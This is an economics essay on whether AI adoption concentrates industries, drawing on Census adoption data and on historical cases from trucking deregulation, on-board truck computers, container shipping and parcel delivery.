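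Why would AI stop favouring large firms just as its use took off? Firooz, Leduc and Liu suggest that it spread to smaller ones, which began to win back customers. The kind of AI may matter too. They cite work by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheap cloud computing, which arrived with Amazon Web Services, favoured large firms with plenty of data, while the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helped smaller ones. (In China, by contrast, Lu, Phillips and Yang found that AI adoption went with more concentration.)

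Job adverts may also have become a worse measure of AI use. A firm that built its own AI in 2015 had to advertise for specialists, but a firm that pays for an AI service in 2025 may not advertise for anyone. If adverts now miss much of the AI that firms use, a real link could look like zero. Adverts also exaggerate the lead of large firms, because a company that posts 1,000 adverts has many more chances to mention AI than one that posts two. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, found that almost 6% of firms had an advert mentioning AI at the end of 2025, compared with half of the 1% of firms with the most adverts. The method can also count firms that have nothing to do with AI. The economists' list of search terms for newer AI skills, which ChatGPT drew up, includes "transformers" and "palm". Unless they filtered the results further, an electricity company looking for someone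 to repair its transformers could be counted as an AI adopter.

Bad measurement probably isn't the whole explanation, since a measure that had become pure noise should also have lost its link with markups. AI may not yet have changed most firms enough to move market shares, and that explanation is hard to dismiss. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. If AI had changed so little, the strong link before 2019 needs another explanation. One possibility is that firms already on their way to dominance could best afford AI specialists.

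### A rise, then a fall

Firooz, Leduc and Liu built a model to explain the change. Much as in the robot model, large firms that already use AI gain market share at first, and smaller firms that adopt it later win some of it back, so concentration rises and then falls as adoption spreads. With the model fitted to American data, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The economists put the actual rate at about 18%, so they expect further adoption to make industries less concentrated.

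Even when firms can train AI on their own data, the top firms' share rises at first and then falls once enough others adopt AI. In this version of the model, a firm's data grow in proportion to its output, which might have been expected to keep large firms permanently ahead.

Markups can keep rising after concentration has started to fall. If AI spreads because suppliers get better at making it, the firms that use it pass on only part of their savings to customers, and the average markup keeps rising as AI spreads. If it spreads because the fixed cost of adopting it drops, the average markup rises and then falls, because later adopters are smaller firms with thinner margins. Firooz, Leduc and Liu infer from the persistent link between AI and markups that AI has spread mainly because of better supply. Customers in 2030 might therefore have more firms to choose from but still pay prices further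 above cost.

I would not lean on the figure of 15%.

 

The result depends first on the measure of concentration. The model tracks the sales share of the top 10% of firms, and its largest firms always adopt before smaller ones, so until adoption reaches 10%, every new user is in the top group. The sales share of the top 1% also rises and then falls as adoption spreads, but its peak may come at a different rate of adoption. The model also compares only economies that have already settled down, so it leaves out small firms that fail while waiting for AI to get cheaper.

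In the same model, firms with market power produce less than would be best for society, because selling more would mean cutting their prices. A subsidy on AI users' revenue gets them to produce more, and it draws in smaller users, so the top firms' share falls even as the average markup rises. The best subsidy is about 3% of revenue, and it benefits people as much as a 0.35% increase in consumption would. If firms can train AI on their own data, the best subsidy rises to 4% and the benefit to 0.4%. A small tax on AI users would at first increase concentration.

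For robots, Firooz and colleagues put the best subsidy at 1.41% of the robots' value, with a long-run gain worth 4.23% of consumption. But people have to consume less and work more while the economy builds the robots. Counting that period lowers the best subsidy to 0.64% and the gain to 0.43%. The AI model leaves out this transition, so its 3% might also shrink. Both models measure a policy's benefit by how much people consume and work, and neither includes any harm from a few organisations directing a great many machines.

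### How many firms use AI?

Where the United States sits on the hump depends on what counts as using AI. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Firooz, Leduc and Liu fitted their model to the broader measure. On the narrower measure, the country had not yet reached the peak at 15%, although fitting the model to that measure might have moved the peak.

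The rate has risen since. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the rate at 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November. Between those two surveys, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question to comply with an executive order. The new wording had little visible effect on the answers.

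Willison (2026) broke the figures down by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaging six surveys up to 4 October.

| Employees | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Large firms use AI most often, but the smallest businesses use it slightly more often than those with 5 to 19 employees. A high fixed cost would not produce that pattern. In the model, every firm above a certain productivity level adopts AI and no firm below it does. That does not closely match the data, in which most large firms report not using AI while nearly a quarter of the smallest report using it.

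But small firms do not seem to be catching up. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the AI adoption rate rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. The average for all businesses, calculated the same way, rose from about 18% to about 23%. Both rates grew by roughly a third, so the gap in percentage points widened. If newcomers are eroding the position of large firms, they are not doing it by adopting AI faster.

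### From AI tools to fleets

The Census survey counts a florist who had a chatbot write one advert last week as an AI user, along with an insurer that has 4,000 agents settling claims. Most businesses that say they use AI are probably closer to the florist. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a longer set of Census questions covering November 2025 to January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Employees' own use was mainly for writing, analysing documents and looking things up. Only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

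Bonney and colleagues also show that the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, so the average firm using AI had about twice as many employees as the average firm that didn't. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

A fleet of agents is more like a factory robot than the florist's chatbot, because it does the work itself and a firm has to rebuild part of its operation around it. Robot use was about three times as common among the very largest firms as among those a little above the middle. Use of any kind of AI is less than twice as common among firms with at least 250 employees as among those with fewer than five. If fleets need as much preparation as robots, they may at first spread more like robots did, and a country could be past the peak for AI tools while still approaching it for fleets.

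Deeper use of AI may indeed have different effects. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that put AI into their business functions and invested in it for their operations tended to have falling employment. Employees' use of AI for their own tasks showed no such link once the economists accounted for the deeper uses. This is a correlation, and shrinking firms may be keener to automate. But it suggests that counting firms whose staff use a chatbot is a poor way to predict what happens when agents take over whole jobs.

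The comparison with robots could also be too pessimistic about small firms. Many firms already pay for AI by use, whereas they can't rent a welding robot by the minute. How closely fleets of AI agents follow the robots' pattern will depend a lot on how much of the preparation suppliers can do for their customers.

### Many users, few suppliers

Suppose one firm has 40% of an industry and runs its own agents, while 60 small firms have 1% each and use none. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 40² + 60 × 1² = 1,660. All 60 small firms then rent agents from the same supplier, which lets them take a combined 15 points of market share from the leader. The leader now has 25%, each small firm has 1.25%, and the index has dropped to about 719. But 75% of the industry's output now depends on the supplier's software, whereas before, no more than 40% depended on any one organisation's software.

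The hump model can't show this, because it assumes that anyone who pays the cost of entry can become an AI supplier. Its suppliers sell slightly different products, each priced 50% above cost, and new ones enter until the profit just covers the cost of entry. Quadrupling their number halves the effective price of AI to users. The model doesn't cover a world with two or three suppliers who could raise prices or refuse to serve a customer. So its forecast of falling concentration applies only to the firms that use AI, not to the firms that make it.

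*Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris et al., 2026), a study for the OECD, looked separately at firms that use AI and firms that develop it. Firms that adopted older, non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power. The evidence on generative AI is more indirect because it is based on firms' exposure to the technology, and it suggests opportunities for small firms as well as advantages for firms with strong existing capabilities. The results for developers are less mixed. Where a few firms account for most AI innovation, sales are also more concentrated, and firms that patent AI have seen their markups grow faster, especially in information technology, where AI is the product. There are many new AI companies, but large incumbents often buy them. These findings are also correlations, though they are consistent with the idea that market power from AI goes mainly to the firms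 that make it.

The market for models has nonetheless become more crowded. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight, and a developer typically stayed in that group for only a few months. Developers that lose their lead that quickly can't have much power over prices. However, these counts don't show how customers are divided among developers, and the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it.

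Falling prices may also help firms that run fleets of agents less than firms that run chatbots. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and an agent can use many times more tokens on one task than a chatbot uses on one question. If the price per token falls by 80% and an agent uses 50 times as many tokens, its task costs ten times what the chatbot's question cost before the price fell. A firm with thousands of agents would care a great deal about its supplier's prices and any discount a larger rival had negotiated.

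There are even fewer firms further up the supply chain. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. Those shares are three years old, but the cost of building a rival has not come down. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Most of the 47 developers have to rent or buy computing power, and some of the companies that sell it also make competing models.

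## How did deregulation and on-board computers change who owned the trucks?

Firms have not used AI agents long enough to show where an industry settles once the technology has spread, but American trucking has a longer record. In 1980 Congress removed many of the rules that had kept new carriers out, and from the late 1980s carriers installed computers that recorded what drivers did on the road. Deregulation concentrated one half of the industry and left the other fragmented. The computers shifted trucks between kinds of owners, and which kind of owner gained trucks depended on what the computers could do.

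### Two kinds of trucking

A truckload carrier fills a trailer at one customer's dock and drives the goods to their destination. A less-than-truckload carrier combines shipments from many customers. Its local drivers bring the shipments to a terminal, where workers sort them into full trailers. The trailers run on fixed routes to other terminals, where other local drivers pick up the shipments and deliver them. Burks, Monaco and Myers-Kuykindall (2004), in *Trends in the Use of Large Trucks*, put a typical less-than-truckload shipment at about 1,000 pounds and a full load at 10,000 to 48,000 pounds. A truckload carrier needs a truck, a driver and someone to find the next load, while a less-than-truckload carrier also needs terminals and enough freight passing through them.

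Before 1980, regulation blurred this difference. From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) decided which carriers could haul which goods on which routes. A newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and if an existing carrier objected, the newcomer almost always lost. The practical way to enter was to buy another carrier's rights, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The economist Thomas Gale Moore, a supporter of deregulation, gives an example on Econlib. If a carrier with the right to drive from Cleveland to Buffalo bought the right to drive from Buffalo to Pittsburgh, it had to take freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter. Carriers also set most prices jointly, under an exemption from antitrust law. Carriers with terminals held many of the rights, so they hauled a lot of full loads that didn't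 have to go through a terminal.

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 shifted the burden of proof to existing carriers, who now had to show that a newcomer would harm the public interest. It required the ICC to drop most limits on what carriers could haul and which routes they could use, and it let them raise or cut their rates by 15% without challenge. The ICC had already begun to make many of these changes. Tang (1999), in *Impacts of Deregulation on the Performance of Trucking Firms*, writes that the Act also banned joint price-setting, but Moore, writing after 1990, complained that truckers could still agree on price increases. Most states continued to regulate trucking within their borders until 1994.

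By 1990 the country had more than 40,000 licensed carriers, over twice as many as in 1980, and the rights that had once been very expensive were worth almost nothing. Truckload rates fell by about 25% after inflation between 1977 and 1982, according to Moore. But 1982 was a recession year, which would have pushed rates down anyway, and some of the saving came from lower pay for drivers. Most newcomers hired non-union drivers, and the unionised share of the workforce dropped from around 60% in the late 1970s to 28% in 1985.

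### Why only one kind became concentrated

Carriers had warned that a few giant firms would take over without regulation. Tang reports figures from Corsi and Stowers, who measured the share of revenue that went to the eight largest carriers of each kind.

| Share of revenue of the eight largest carriers | 1977 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Less-than-truckload | 26% | 49% |
| Truckload | 22% | 19% |

The warning was about half right. Keaton (1994), in *Economies of Density and the Structure of the Less-than-Truckload Motor Carrier Industry*, traces the difference to terminals. Stott and Davis, a carrier in upstate New York, handled 204,000 shipments in 1991, or about 800 each working day, and was profitable because they were close together. Keaton imagines the same 800 spread across the whole country. A national carrier had around 600 local terminals. With that many, Stott and Davis would send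 out 1.33 shipments a day from each terminal, compared with about 100 at a large national carrier, so its trucks would leave almost empty or wait weeks to fill up. If it opened only eight terminals instead, its local drivers would have to travel hundreds of miles to reach some customers.

Economists call this an economy of density: the cost of each shipment falls as a carrier handles more shipments in the same area. It is different from an economy of scale, where cost falls as the whole firm grows. Stott and Davis had 1.3% of the shipments of Yellow Freight, the industry leader, but it spent 92.5 cents to earn each dollar of revenue while Yellow spent 98.9. (It also paid its workers less.)

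A carrier that doubles the length and width of its territory has four times the area to cover, so it needs four times the shipments to keep the same density. Keaton's data on surviving carriers roughly follow this rule. A carrier whose average haul was 200 miles seemed to need at least 60,000 shipments a year. At 400 miles it seemed to need about 250,000, and at 800 miles between one and two million. These thresholds come from looking at plotted data, without a statistical test.

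In Keaton's sample, the number of less-than-truckload carriers fell from 314 in 1978 to 93 in 1991. Most of those that disappeared probably went out of business, though some merged or switched to full loads. The losses were heaviest among carriers with average hauls under 200 miles, whose number fell from 222 to 29. Many of these short-haul carriers had depended on freight handed over by bigger carriers that had no right to deliver it themselves. After 1980 the bigger carriers could make those deliveries, so density does not fully explain the losses.

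Regional carriers did well, however. A national carrier sends nearly every shipment through at least one large sorting hub, which fills its trucks but slows short trips. A regional carrier can often drive straight from one local terminal to another and deliver the next day. The three largest national carriers all bought or started regional carriers to enter that business, which suggests their existing networks were not well suited to it.

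Truckload carriers don't need terminals, so a newcomer with one truck could compete for a single load almost at once. Burks and colleagues describe thousands of small firms entering after 1980 and taking most of the full loads from carriers with terminals. By 1997 there were 15,278 long-distance truckload firms in general freight and 1,835 less-than-truckload firms. The less-than-truckload firms had about four times as much revenue on average.

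The concentration does not seem to have produced monopoly pricing. Economists who compared less-than-truckload carriers' pricing before and after the reform found no sign of it in the more concentrated industry. They did find market power several years before 1980, when regulation protected it. Across the trucking industry, revenue per mile fell by about a third between 1977 and 1987, slightly more than costs did. One would expect revenue to have fallen less than costs if a few large carriers had gained the power to charge what they liked.

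Concentration figures for trucking also depend heavily on which firms they cover. Tang's Herfindahl-Hirschman index for publicly traded carriers fell from 2,170 in 1991 to 1,540 in 1997. The 1991 figure would count as highly concentrated under today's American guidelines. But the smallest of these companies had sales of $69 million in 1997, and the index leaves out the tens of thousands of carriers below them. The fall is more informative than the level, though it too describes only the largest carriers.

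### Half a million carriers

The American Trucking Associations' *Navigate the Challenges of 2026 with Trucking's Trusted Roadmap* (2026) counts about 580,000 authorised interstate carriers, more than 99% of which have 100 trucks or fewer. *Registration Statistics* (2026), from the federal safety regulator FMCSA, lists far more carriers, 2,085,534 as of June 2026, because it includes bus companies, firms that carry only their own goods, and carriers that never leave their home state.

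According to FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025 Overview* (2025), 52.9% of carriers have a single truck and 91.5% have ten or fewer. A year earlier, FleetOwner's figures were 66.2% and 99.5%. Half a million firms are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the counting method probably changed.

The number of firms makes the industry look more fragmented than it is. According to FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025* (2025), fleets with at least five trucks run most of the trucks, although they make up less than a fifth of carriers. Large carriers also still buy each other. In early 2026, Werner, the 11th-largest for-hire carrier in FleetOwner's ranking (2026), announced that it was buying the 55th-largest.

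Larger truckload fleets do save on some costs. *An Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), from the industry's research institute, ATRI, reports that fleets of 26 to 250 trucks spent up to 56% more per mile on trailers than larger fleets did. But fleets with fewer than 26 trucks spent much less than the mid-sized ones because they more often bought used trailers.

Small carriers can also use freight brokers to find loads. Craig Fuller, the chief executive of a freight data company, argues in FreightWaves' *Mom and pops are taking significant share of trucking industry* that brokers have kept small carriers in business. Because a broker finds the customer, a carrier with three trucks does not need a sales team. Brokers handled less than 6% of truckload freight in 2000 and 19% in 2018, and Fuller's company estimates that their share reached as much as 30% during the pandemic.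 The carriers stayed small partly because brokers took over finding customers, a job in which larger companies have an advantage. A count of carriers does not measure how concentrated the brokers are.

### A careful driver or an obedient truck

Deregulation changed the number of carriers, and on-board computers changed who owned the trucks they sent out. A carrier can hire a driver and supply the truck, or contract with a driver who owns one. Baker and Hubbard (2004) explain this choice as a trade-off between two drawbacks.

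The first cost comes from careless driving. A truck lasts longest at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver may prefer to go fast and then take a long break. Before on-board computers, the carrier knew little more than whether the truck had arrived on time. Drivers who own their trucks pay for the wear themselves, so they have a reason to drive carefully.

The second problem is bargaining over the return trip. A truck that has delivered its load 300 miles from home should carry something back, and dispatchers usually arrange this while the truck is on its way, because they don't know earlier what freight will be available. Owner-drivers, who hold the residual control rights over their trucks, can refuse the load. The dispatcher may therefore not line up an urgent pickup that the driver might turn down. The driver may look for other loads just to strengthen their bargaining position, and the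 two may waste an afternoon haggling.

If this account is right, drivers should own trucks more often on long hauls, where they have more chance to speed and make up time. They should also own them more often when return loads are rare. A logging trailer, for example, goes back to the forest empty, so there is no return load to haggle over. Baker and Hubbard tested both predictions with the Census Bureau's truck surveys, which covered 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The table shows the percentage of trucks owned by their drivers.

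| Usual distance from base | Return loads common, 1987 | Return loads rare, 1987 | Return loads common, 1992 | Return loads rare, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| 50–200 miles | 10.1% | 19.8% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Over 200 miles | 20.8% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 20.2% |

Both patterns appear in both years. Driver ownership also fell in every category, and overall it went from 14.6% to 10.1%.

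Hardly any trucks had on-board computers in 1987, but about a fifth did by 1992. The simpler kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 and stored the truck's speed, braking and engine use for the carrier to check afterwards. A carrier that can see how its employees drive has less need for drivers who own their trucks, but this monitoring does not reduce the bargaining problem with owner-drivers. Baker and Hubbard therefore predicted that computers would reduce driver ownership, especially on long hauls.

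On-board computers made it cheaper to employ people, so carriers employed more of them. Firms grew larger for this reason rather than because of a fixed cost of adoption. A carrier with ten trucks could buy ten recorders for $5,000, and a carrier with a thousand trucks would pay about as much for each one, so size gave no great advantage in buying the technology.

### How much the computers mattered

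The surveys did not follow the same trucks from year to year. Baker and Hubbard grouped the trucks by state, product, trailer and distance, so that one group might be long-distance hauls of refrigerated food by trucks based in California. Then they checked whether the groups that adopted more computers also moved further towards company drivers:

ln[s₁₉₉₂/(1 − s₁₉₉₂)] − ln[s₁₉₈₇/(1 − s₁₉₈₇)] = δd + controls + error

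Here s is the share of a group's trucks with company drivers, so s/(1 − s) is the number of company drivers for each owner-driver. The share of trucks with computers in 1992 is d, and δ measures how strongly the two are linked. Comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences between groups, such as Californian food and Texan steel.

The main estimate of δ was 0.53. An increase in computer use from zero to 20% was associated with an 8% fall in the owner-drivers' share, and a 15% fall on long hauls. The share actually fell by about 30%, so computers would account for slightly more than a quarter of the decline.

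A third factor, such as a growing supply of return loads, might have led carriers both to buy computers and to hire drivers. To allow for this, Baker and Hubbard used only the differences in computer use that the type of cargo could predict. Petroleum carriers, for example, use computers partly to satisfy their insurers. The type of cargo should not affect bargaining over the return trip, because the trailer is empty by then. Using this method, they found that computers explain about half of the decline.

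The evidence that long hauls changed most is weaker. When Baker and Hubbard measured the change in percentage points and included every group, the estimated effect on long hauls was close to zero. They reasonably object that almost half of the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so the owner-driver share in those groups could not fall. The long-haul effect did appear across all the groups when they kept the ratio and adjusted each group's share towards the average for hauls of that distance, but in one version it was not reliably different from the effect on medium hauls. The estimates for short hauls had the wrong sign, which they attribute to how they had to group the data.

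They also looked for signs that monitoring changed how people drove. Long-haul trucks with trip recorders got more miles per gallon than those without, and the difference was 0.16 miles per gallon larger for company drivers than for owner-drivers. At the fuel prices of the time, that gap was worth about $620 a year for a truck driving 100,000 miles. It is only marginally statistically significant, but it fits the idea that employees had more bad habits to correct.

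A carrier that replaces 50 owner-drivers with 50 employees owns more trucks and looks like a bigger firm, but it may still dispatch the same number of trucks to the same customers. It has gained final authority over where each truck goes, which no measure of market share would show.

### Monitoring and coordination pulled in opposite directions

About half of America's tractor-trailers belonged to companies whose main business wasn't trucking, such as supermarket chains that delivered to their own shops. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) examined how on-board computers affected whether companies ran these private fleets or hired outside carriers.

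Private fleets are useful when the driver does more than drive. A driver who delivers groceries may also unload them, sort them and put them away. This is awkward for an outside carrier, which needs to know when the truck will be free for its next job. Dispatchers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but only to within two or three hours if the driver had to help with the goods.

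An outside carrier has its own advantage. It owns the truck and keeps more of the profit from a good return load, so it searches harder for one than a broker working for a private fleet would. It also wastes some effort looking for rival customers, to improve its bargaining position. In the model, for any given set of driver's duties, the gain from using an outside carrier is

⅛[(g₁ − θs)² − g₂²]

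where g₁ is how productive it is to search for return loads, g₂ is how productive it is to search for rival customers, s is the extent of the driver's other duties, and θ is how much those duties disrupt the search. If g₁ is 10, g₂ is 6 and the driver only drives, the outside carrier is ahead by 8. If unloading duties make θs equal to 5, the private fleet is ahead by about 1.4.

Trip recorders show how long a driver spent at each stop, which makes it easier to trust employees with extra duties. That should raise s and favour private fleets. A more expensive kind of on-board computer, costing $3,000 to $4,000 in 1992, also reported the truck's location and let dispatchers send messages to the cab. That should raise g₁ and favour outside carriers.

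Surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997 supported both predictions. Where 20% more of the trucks had trip recorders, the private fleets' share grew by about 2 points more. Where tracking computers replaced recorders on 20% of trucks, outside carriers gained about 3 points. Recorders had a measurable effect only for cargo that drivers might usefully handle, such as packaged food and chemicals, and not for lumber or machinery, as one would expect if the driver's other duties explained the effect.

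The net effect on the industry is less certain. Private fleets' share rose from 50.1% to 54.6% and then fell to 51.7%. By the simpler estimates, computers caused about one percentage point of that fall. A second method, meant to rule out other causes, suggests that without computers the private share would have reached almost 60% by 1997, but Baker and Hubbard do not rely on it much because the estimates are so imprecise. They are more confident about the direction of the effect, and they conclude that information technology made some trucking firms larger and others smaller.

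AI agents will probably improve both monitoring and coordination, so their effect on ownership is hard to predict from theory alone. In trucking, better monitoring shifted ownership of trucks from drivers to companies, while better coordination shifted it from customers to specialist carriers by making it easier to buy transport from someone else. This second shift is broadly consistent with Coase's reasoning.

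### When monitoring became compulsory

Since December 2017, federal rules have required most long-haul drivers to log their hours on an electronic device connected to the engine. Paper logs had been easy to falsify. Half of long-haul trucks already had some kind of on-board computer by 1997, so the mandate mattered most to carriers that had chosen not to install one. Many of those carriers were presumably small.

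A mandate may not have the same effect as computers that carriers choose to buy. Owner-drivers have to pay for the device but gain little from it, because they have no employees to monitor. A small carrier whose drivers used to work past the legal limit loses whatever advantage that gave it. But carriers learn less about how drivers treat the engine from a device that records working hours than they did from a trip recorder, so they have less reason to replace owner-drivers with employees.

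The mandate has bothered drivers more than companies. Drivers ranked it seventh among their main concerns in 2024, while carriers left it out of their top ten (Murray 2025, *Trucking 101*). These rankings measure irritation, and they leave out any small carriers that had already closed. But Fuller's figures show the number of trucking fleets growing from 2008 into the 2020s, a period that includes the mandate's introduction. If the mandate drove small carriers out, enough others arrived to replace them. Freight demand rose and fell sharply in those years, so the totals can't show how many small carriers there would have been without the mandate.

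### Without a driver

Owning the truck gave drivers a reason to look after it when nobody could watch them. A driverless truck has no driver to motivate, and its computers record everything it does, so the main economic reason for owner-drivers disappears. This matters a great deal because more than half the firms in the industry have only one truck, and in most of them the owner is presumably also the driver. Someone could still own a single driverless truck as an investment, but it would no longer provide them with a job.

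The problem of care does not disappear completely, because the supplier's software controls how hard the truck brakes while the carrier pays for the tyres. A contract could deal with this, since both sides can measure braking as long as the carrier gets to see the data.

Automation could also weaken the carrier's own position. A truck with nobody on board cannot unload groceries, so s is zero and the model's comparison depends only on g₁ and g₂. This helps outside carriers, because private fleets lose the service that justified many of them. But outside carriers win in the model because owning the truck makes them search harder for return loads, and that extra motivation would add little if AI agents could search every available load for a few cents. A supermarket chain could own driverless trucks and let an agent find loads for the trip home. The software supplier could also buy trucks and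 sell transport by the mile. A carrier would then need some other advantage, perhaps being better at repairs or having customers who trust it.

Less-than-truckload carriers are better protected, because somebody still has to collect, sort and deliver the shipments. Driverless trucks might make traffic density less important. Running a half-empty truck between two terminals is expensive partly because the driver is paid as much as for a full one. Without that wage, a carrier with little freight could afford to send trucks more often, and a national carrier could skip the sorting hub on more routes.

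Driverless trucks could make it harder to enter the truckload business, which has been the easiest part of trucking to enter. After 1980 a newcomer needed a truck, a driver and an easily obtained permit, and could save money by buying a used trailer. A newcomer with a driverless truck also needs a software licence, which may not transfer when the truck is sold. A supplier that decides which carriers get a licence, and which roads they may use, would have some of the powers that the ICC had before 1980, but the ICC had to hear objections and give reasons for its decisions.

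## Why did some logistics networks and platforms end up with few winners?

Less-than-truckload trucking became concentrated because a carrier needed enough freight to fill its terminals. A few firms also came to dominate container shipping and American parcel delivery, and for a while ride-hailing looked likely to become concentrated too. Economists call such markets winner-take-most, meaning that a small advantage grows until one or a few firms hold most of the business. But the advantage was different in each industry, and some of the leaders still lost their lead.

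### Ships that have to be full

A ship that carries twice as many containers doesn't need twice the crew or burn twice the fuel. The largest ship carried about 8,000 twenty-foot containers in 2000, while today's largest carry more than 24,000 (Petrose, *Economies of Scale and Alliances in Container Shipping*, 2025). According to the International Transport Forum's *The Impact of Mega-Ships* (2015), doubling the largest ships' capacity over ten years cut the vessel's cost per container by about a third.

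The saving disappears if the ship sails with too much empty space. An 18,000-container ship has to be about 91% full to match the cost per container of a full 14,000-container ship, so its owner must find almost 2,400 more containers for every sailing. A weekly service between Asia and northern Europe takes about ten ships, so a shipping line can't try out a single ship the way a haulier can try out a single truck. It has to commit to the whole set and then fill the ships week after week.

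Each increase in ship size has saved less than the one before. The International Transport Forum estimated that the step from about 15,000 to 19,000 containers saved only a sixth to a quarter as much per container as the previous step. Concentration continued anyway, partly because the lines ordered too many ships. Trade stagnated after the financial crisis while new ships kept arriving. Freight rates fell, only half of the main lines made an operating profit in 2014, and lines that were losing money on half-empty ships had a good reason to sell themselves to bigger ones.

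### From one price to a few carriers

Shipping lines had market power long before the industry became concentrated. For more than a century, many governments let the lines on a route form cartels, called conferences, which set common rates and shared out the cargo. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (Otani, 2024) estimates that between 1973 and 1983 the conferences raised prices above marginal cost by roughly 30–70% of the average rate. The resulting profits encouraged new lines to enter and existing ones to build ships.

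The conference system broke down in two stages. Sea-Land, a large American line, left a Pacific conference in 1980 to set its own rates, and in 1984 a US law required conferences on American routes to let every member do so. Conference rates fell by 49% around those two dates, though this simple comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cartels ending from the effects of changes in demand and costs. *Unified Merger List in the Container Shipping Industry from 1966 to 2022* (Otani and Matsuda, 2023) lists eight mergers up to 1990, seven of them after the 1984 law. Once the lines had to compete on price, high costs put them at much greater risk.

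The ten largest shipping lines had 45% of the world's fleet in 2000 and over 80% in 2020, by Petrose's figures. Hansa's *MSC expands market share to new heights* (2026) puts their share at 84.7% in June 2026.

Maersk, the Danish line that led the industry for years, lost its lead despite its size. Its market share peaked at 19.3% in 2018. MSC, a Swiss line, overtook it in early 2022, and by May 2026 Maersk had 13.7%, its lowest share in 20 years, against MSC's 21.5%. Maersk says it chose to put cleaner ships and other logistics services ahead of growth. Sea-Intelligence's *MSC’s gain, Maersk and COSCO’s loss* shows that a line could grow without buying rivals, and that buying one did not guarantee growth. MSC gained almost 10 percentage points of market share between 2010 and 2025 without buying any competitor, while Maersk bought one with about 3% of the market and still ended the period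 with a slightly smaller share.

Growing the way MSC did has since become harder. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that shipyards are full and ships are expensive to charter, which helps explain why Hapag-Lloyd, the fifth-largest line, agreed to buy Zim, the tenth-largest.

### Sharing ships without merging

A shipping line that can't fill giant ships alone can share them with other lines through an alliance. The members agree on the ships, ports and timetable of a service, and each sells its own space at its own price. This has kept some medium-sized lines in business, but it also means that fewer groups decide which ships sail than a list of companies suggests.

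Hansa's figures for June 2026 give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,100 for the world fleet, near the bottom of the American "moderately concentrated" range. Counting each of the three alliances as a single firm raises the index to about 1,900, which is "highly concentrated", even though this increase involves no acquisitions. The second figure overstates joint control because members keep some of their ships outside the alliances.

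Sharing ships could also make it easier to keep prices high. Petrose tested this on data from 2019 to 2024 and found that assuming lines running a service together each set their own price fitted the market better than assuming they set one price. Petrose concludes that the savings from large ships outweigh the harm from market power. The test is useful but not decisive, because the price data are averages for each route and don't show what two lines charged for the same trip. The simulations are harder to believe. In one, large fees that make ships far more expensive to lease end up lowering prices.

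### The cost of a stop

A parcel company can start with one van, but it needs stops that are close together. Suppose a van and driver cost $400 for an eight-hour day, and each delivery takes two minutes at the door. If the stops are four minutes apart, the driver makes 80 deliveries at a cost of $5 each.

If the company has four times as many customers in the same area, the typical distance between neighbouring stops halves, because that distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stops.

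| Stops in the area | Drive to the next stop | Deliveries per van per day | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 minutes | 80 | $5.00 |
| 4× | 2 minutes | 120 | $3.33 |
| 16× | 1 minute | 160 | $2.50 |
| 64× | 30 seconds | 192 | $2.08 |

The first fourfold increase saves $1.67 per delivery and the last saves only 42 cents, because the two minutes at the door never get shorter. A firm with a fair number of parcels in a neighbourhood can therefore come close to the leader's costs. As with regional truck carriers, a company that delivers 1,000 parcels a day only in Denver has about the same cost per stop there as a national carrier with 1,000 parcels in the city. (It can't take a parcel from Denver to Boston, which is why national carriers also need sorting hubs and planes.)

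Pitney Bowes' *Parcel Shipping Index* (2026) gives these figures for the United States in 2025. The shares of parcels follow from its volumes.

| Carrier | Parcels | Share of parcels | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.9 billion | 30% | 15.5% |
| US Postal Service | 6.2 billion | 27% | 14.9% |
| UPS | 4.3 billion | 19% | 31.6% |
| FedEx | 3.9 billion | 17% | 30.8% |
| Others | 1.8 billion | 8% | 7.2% |

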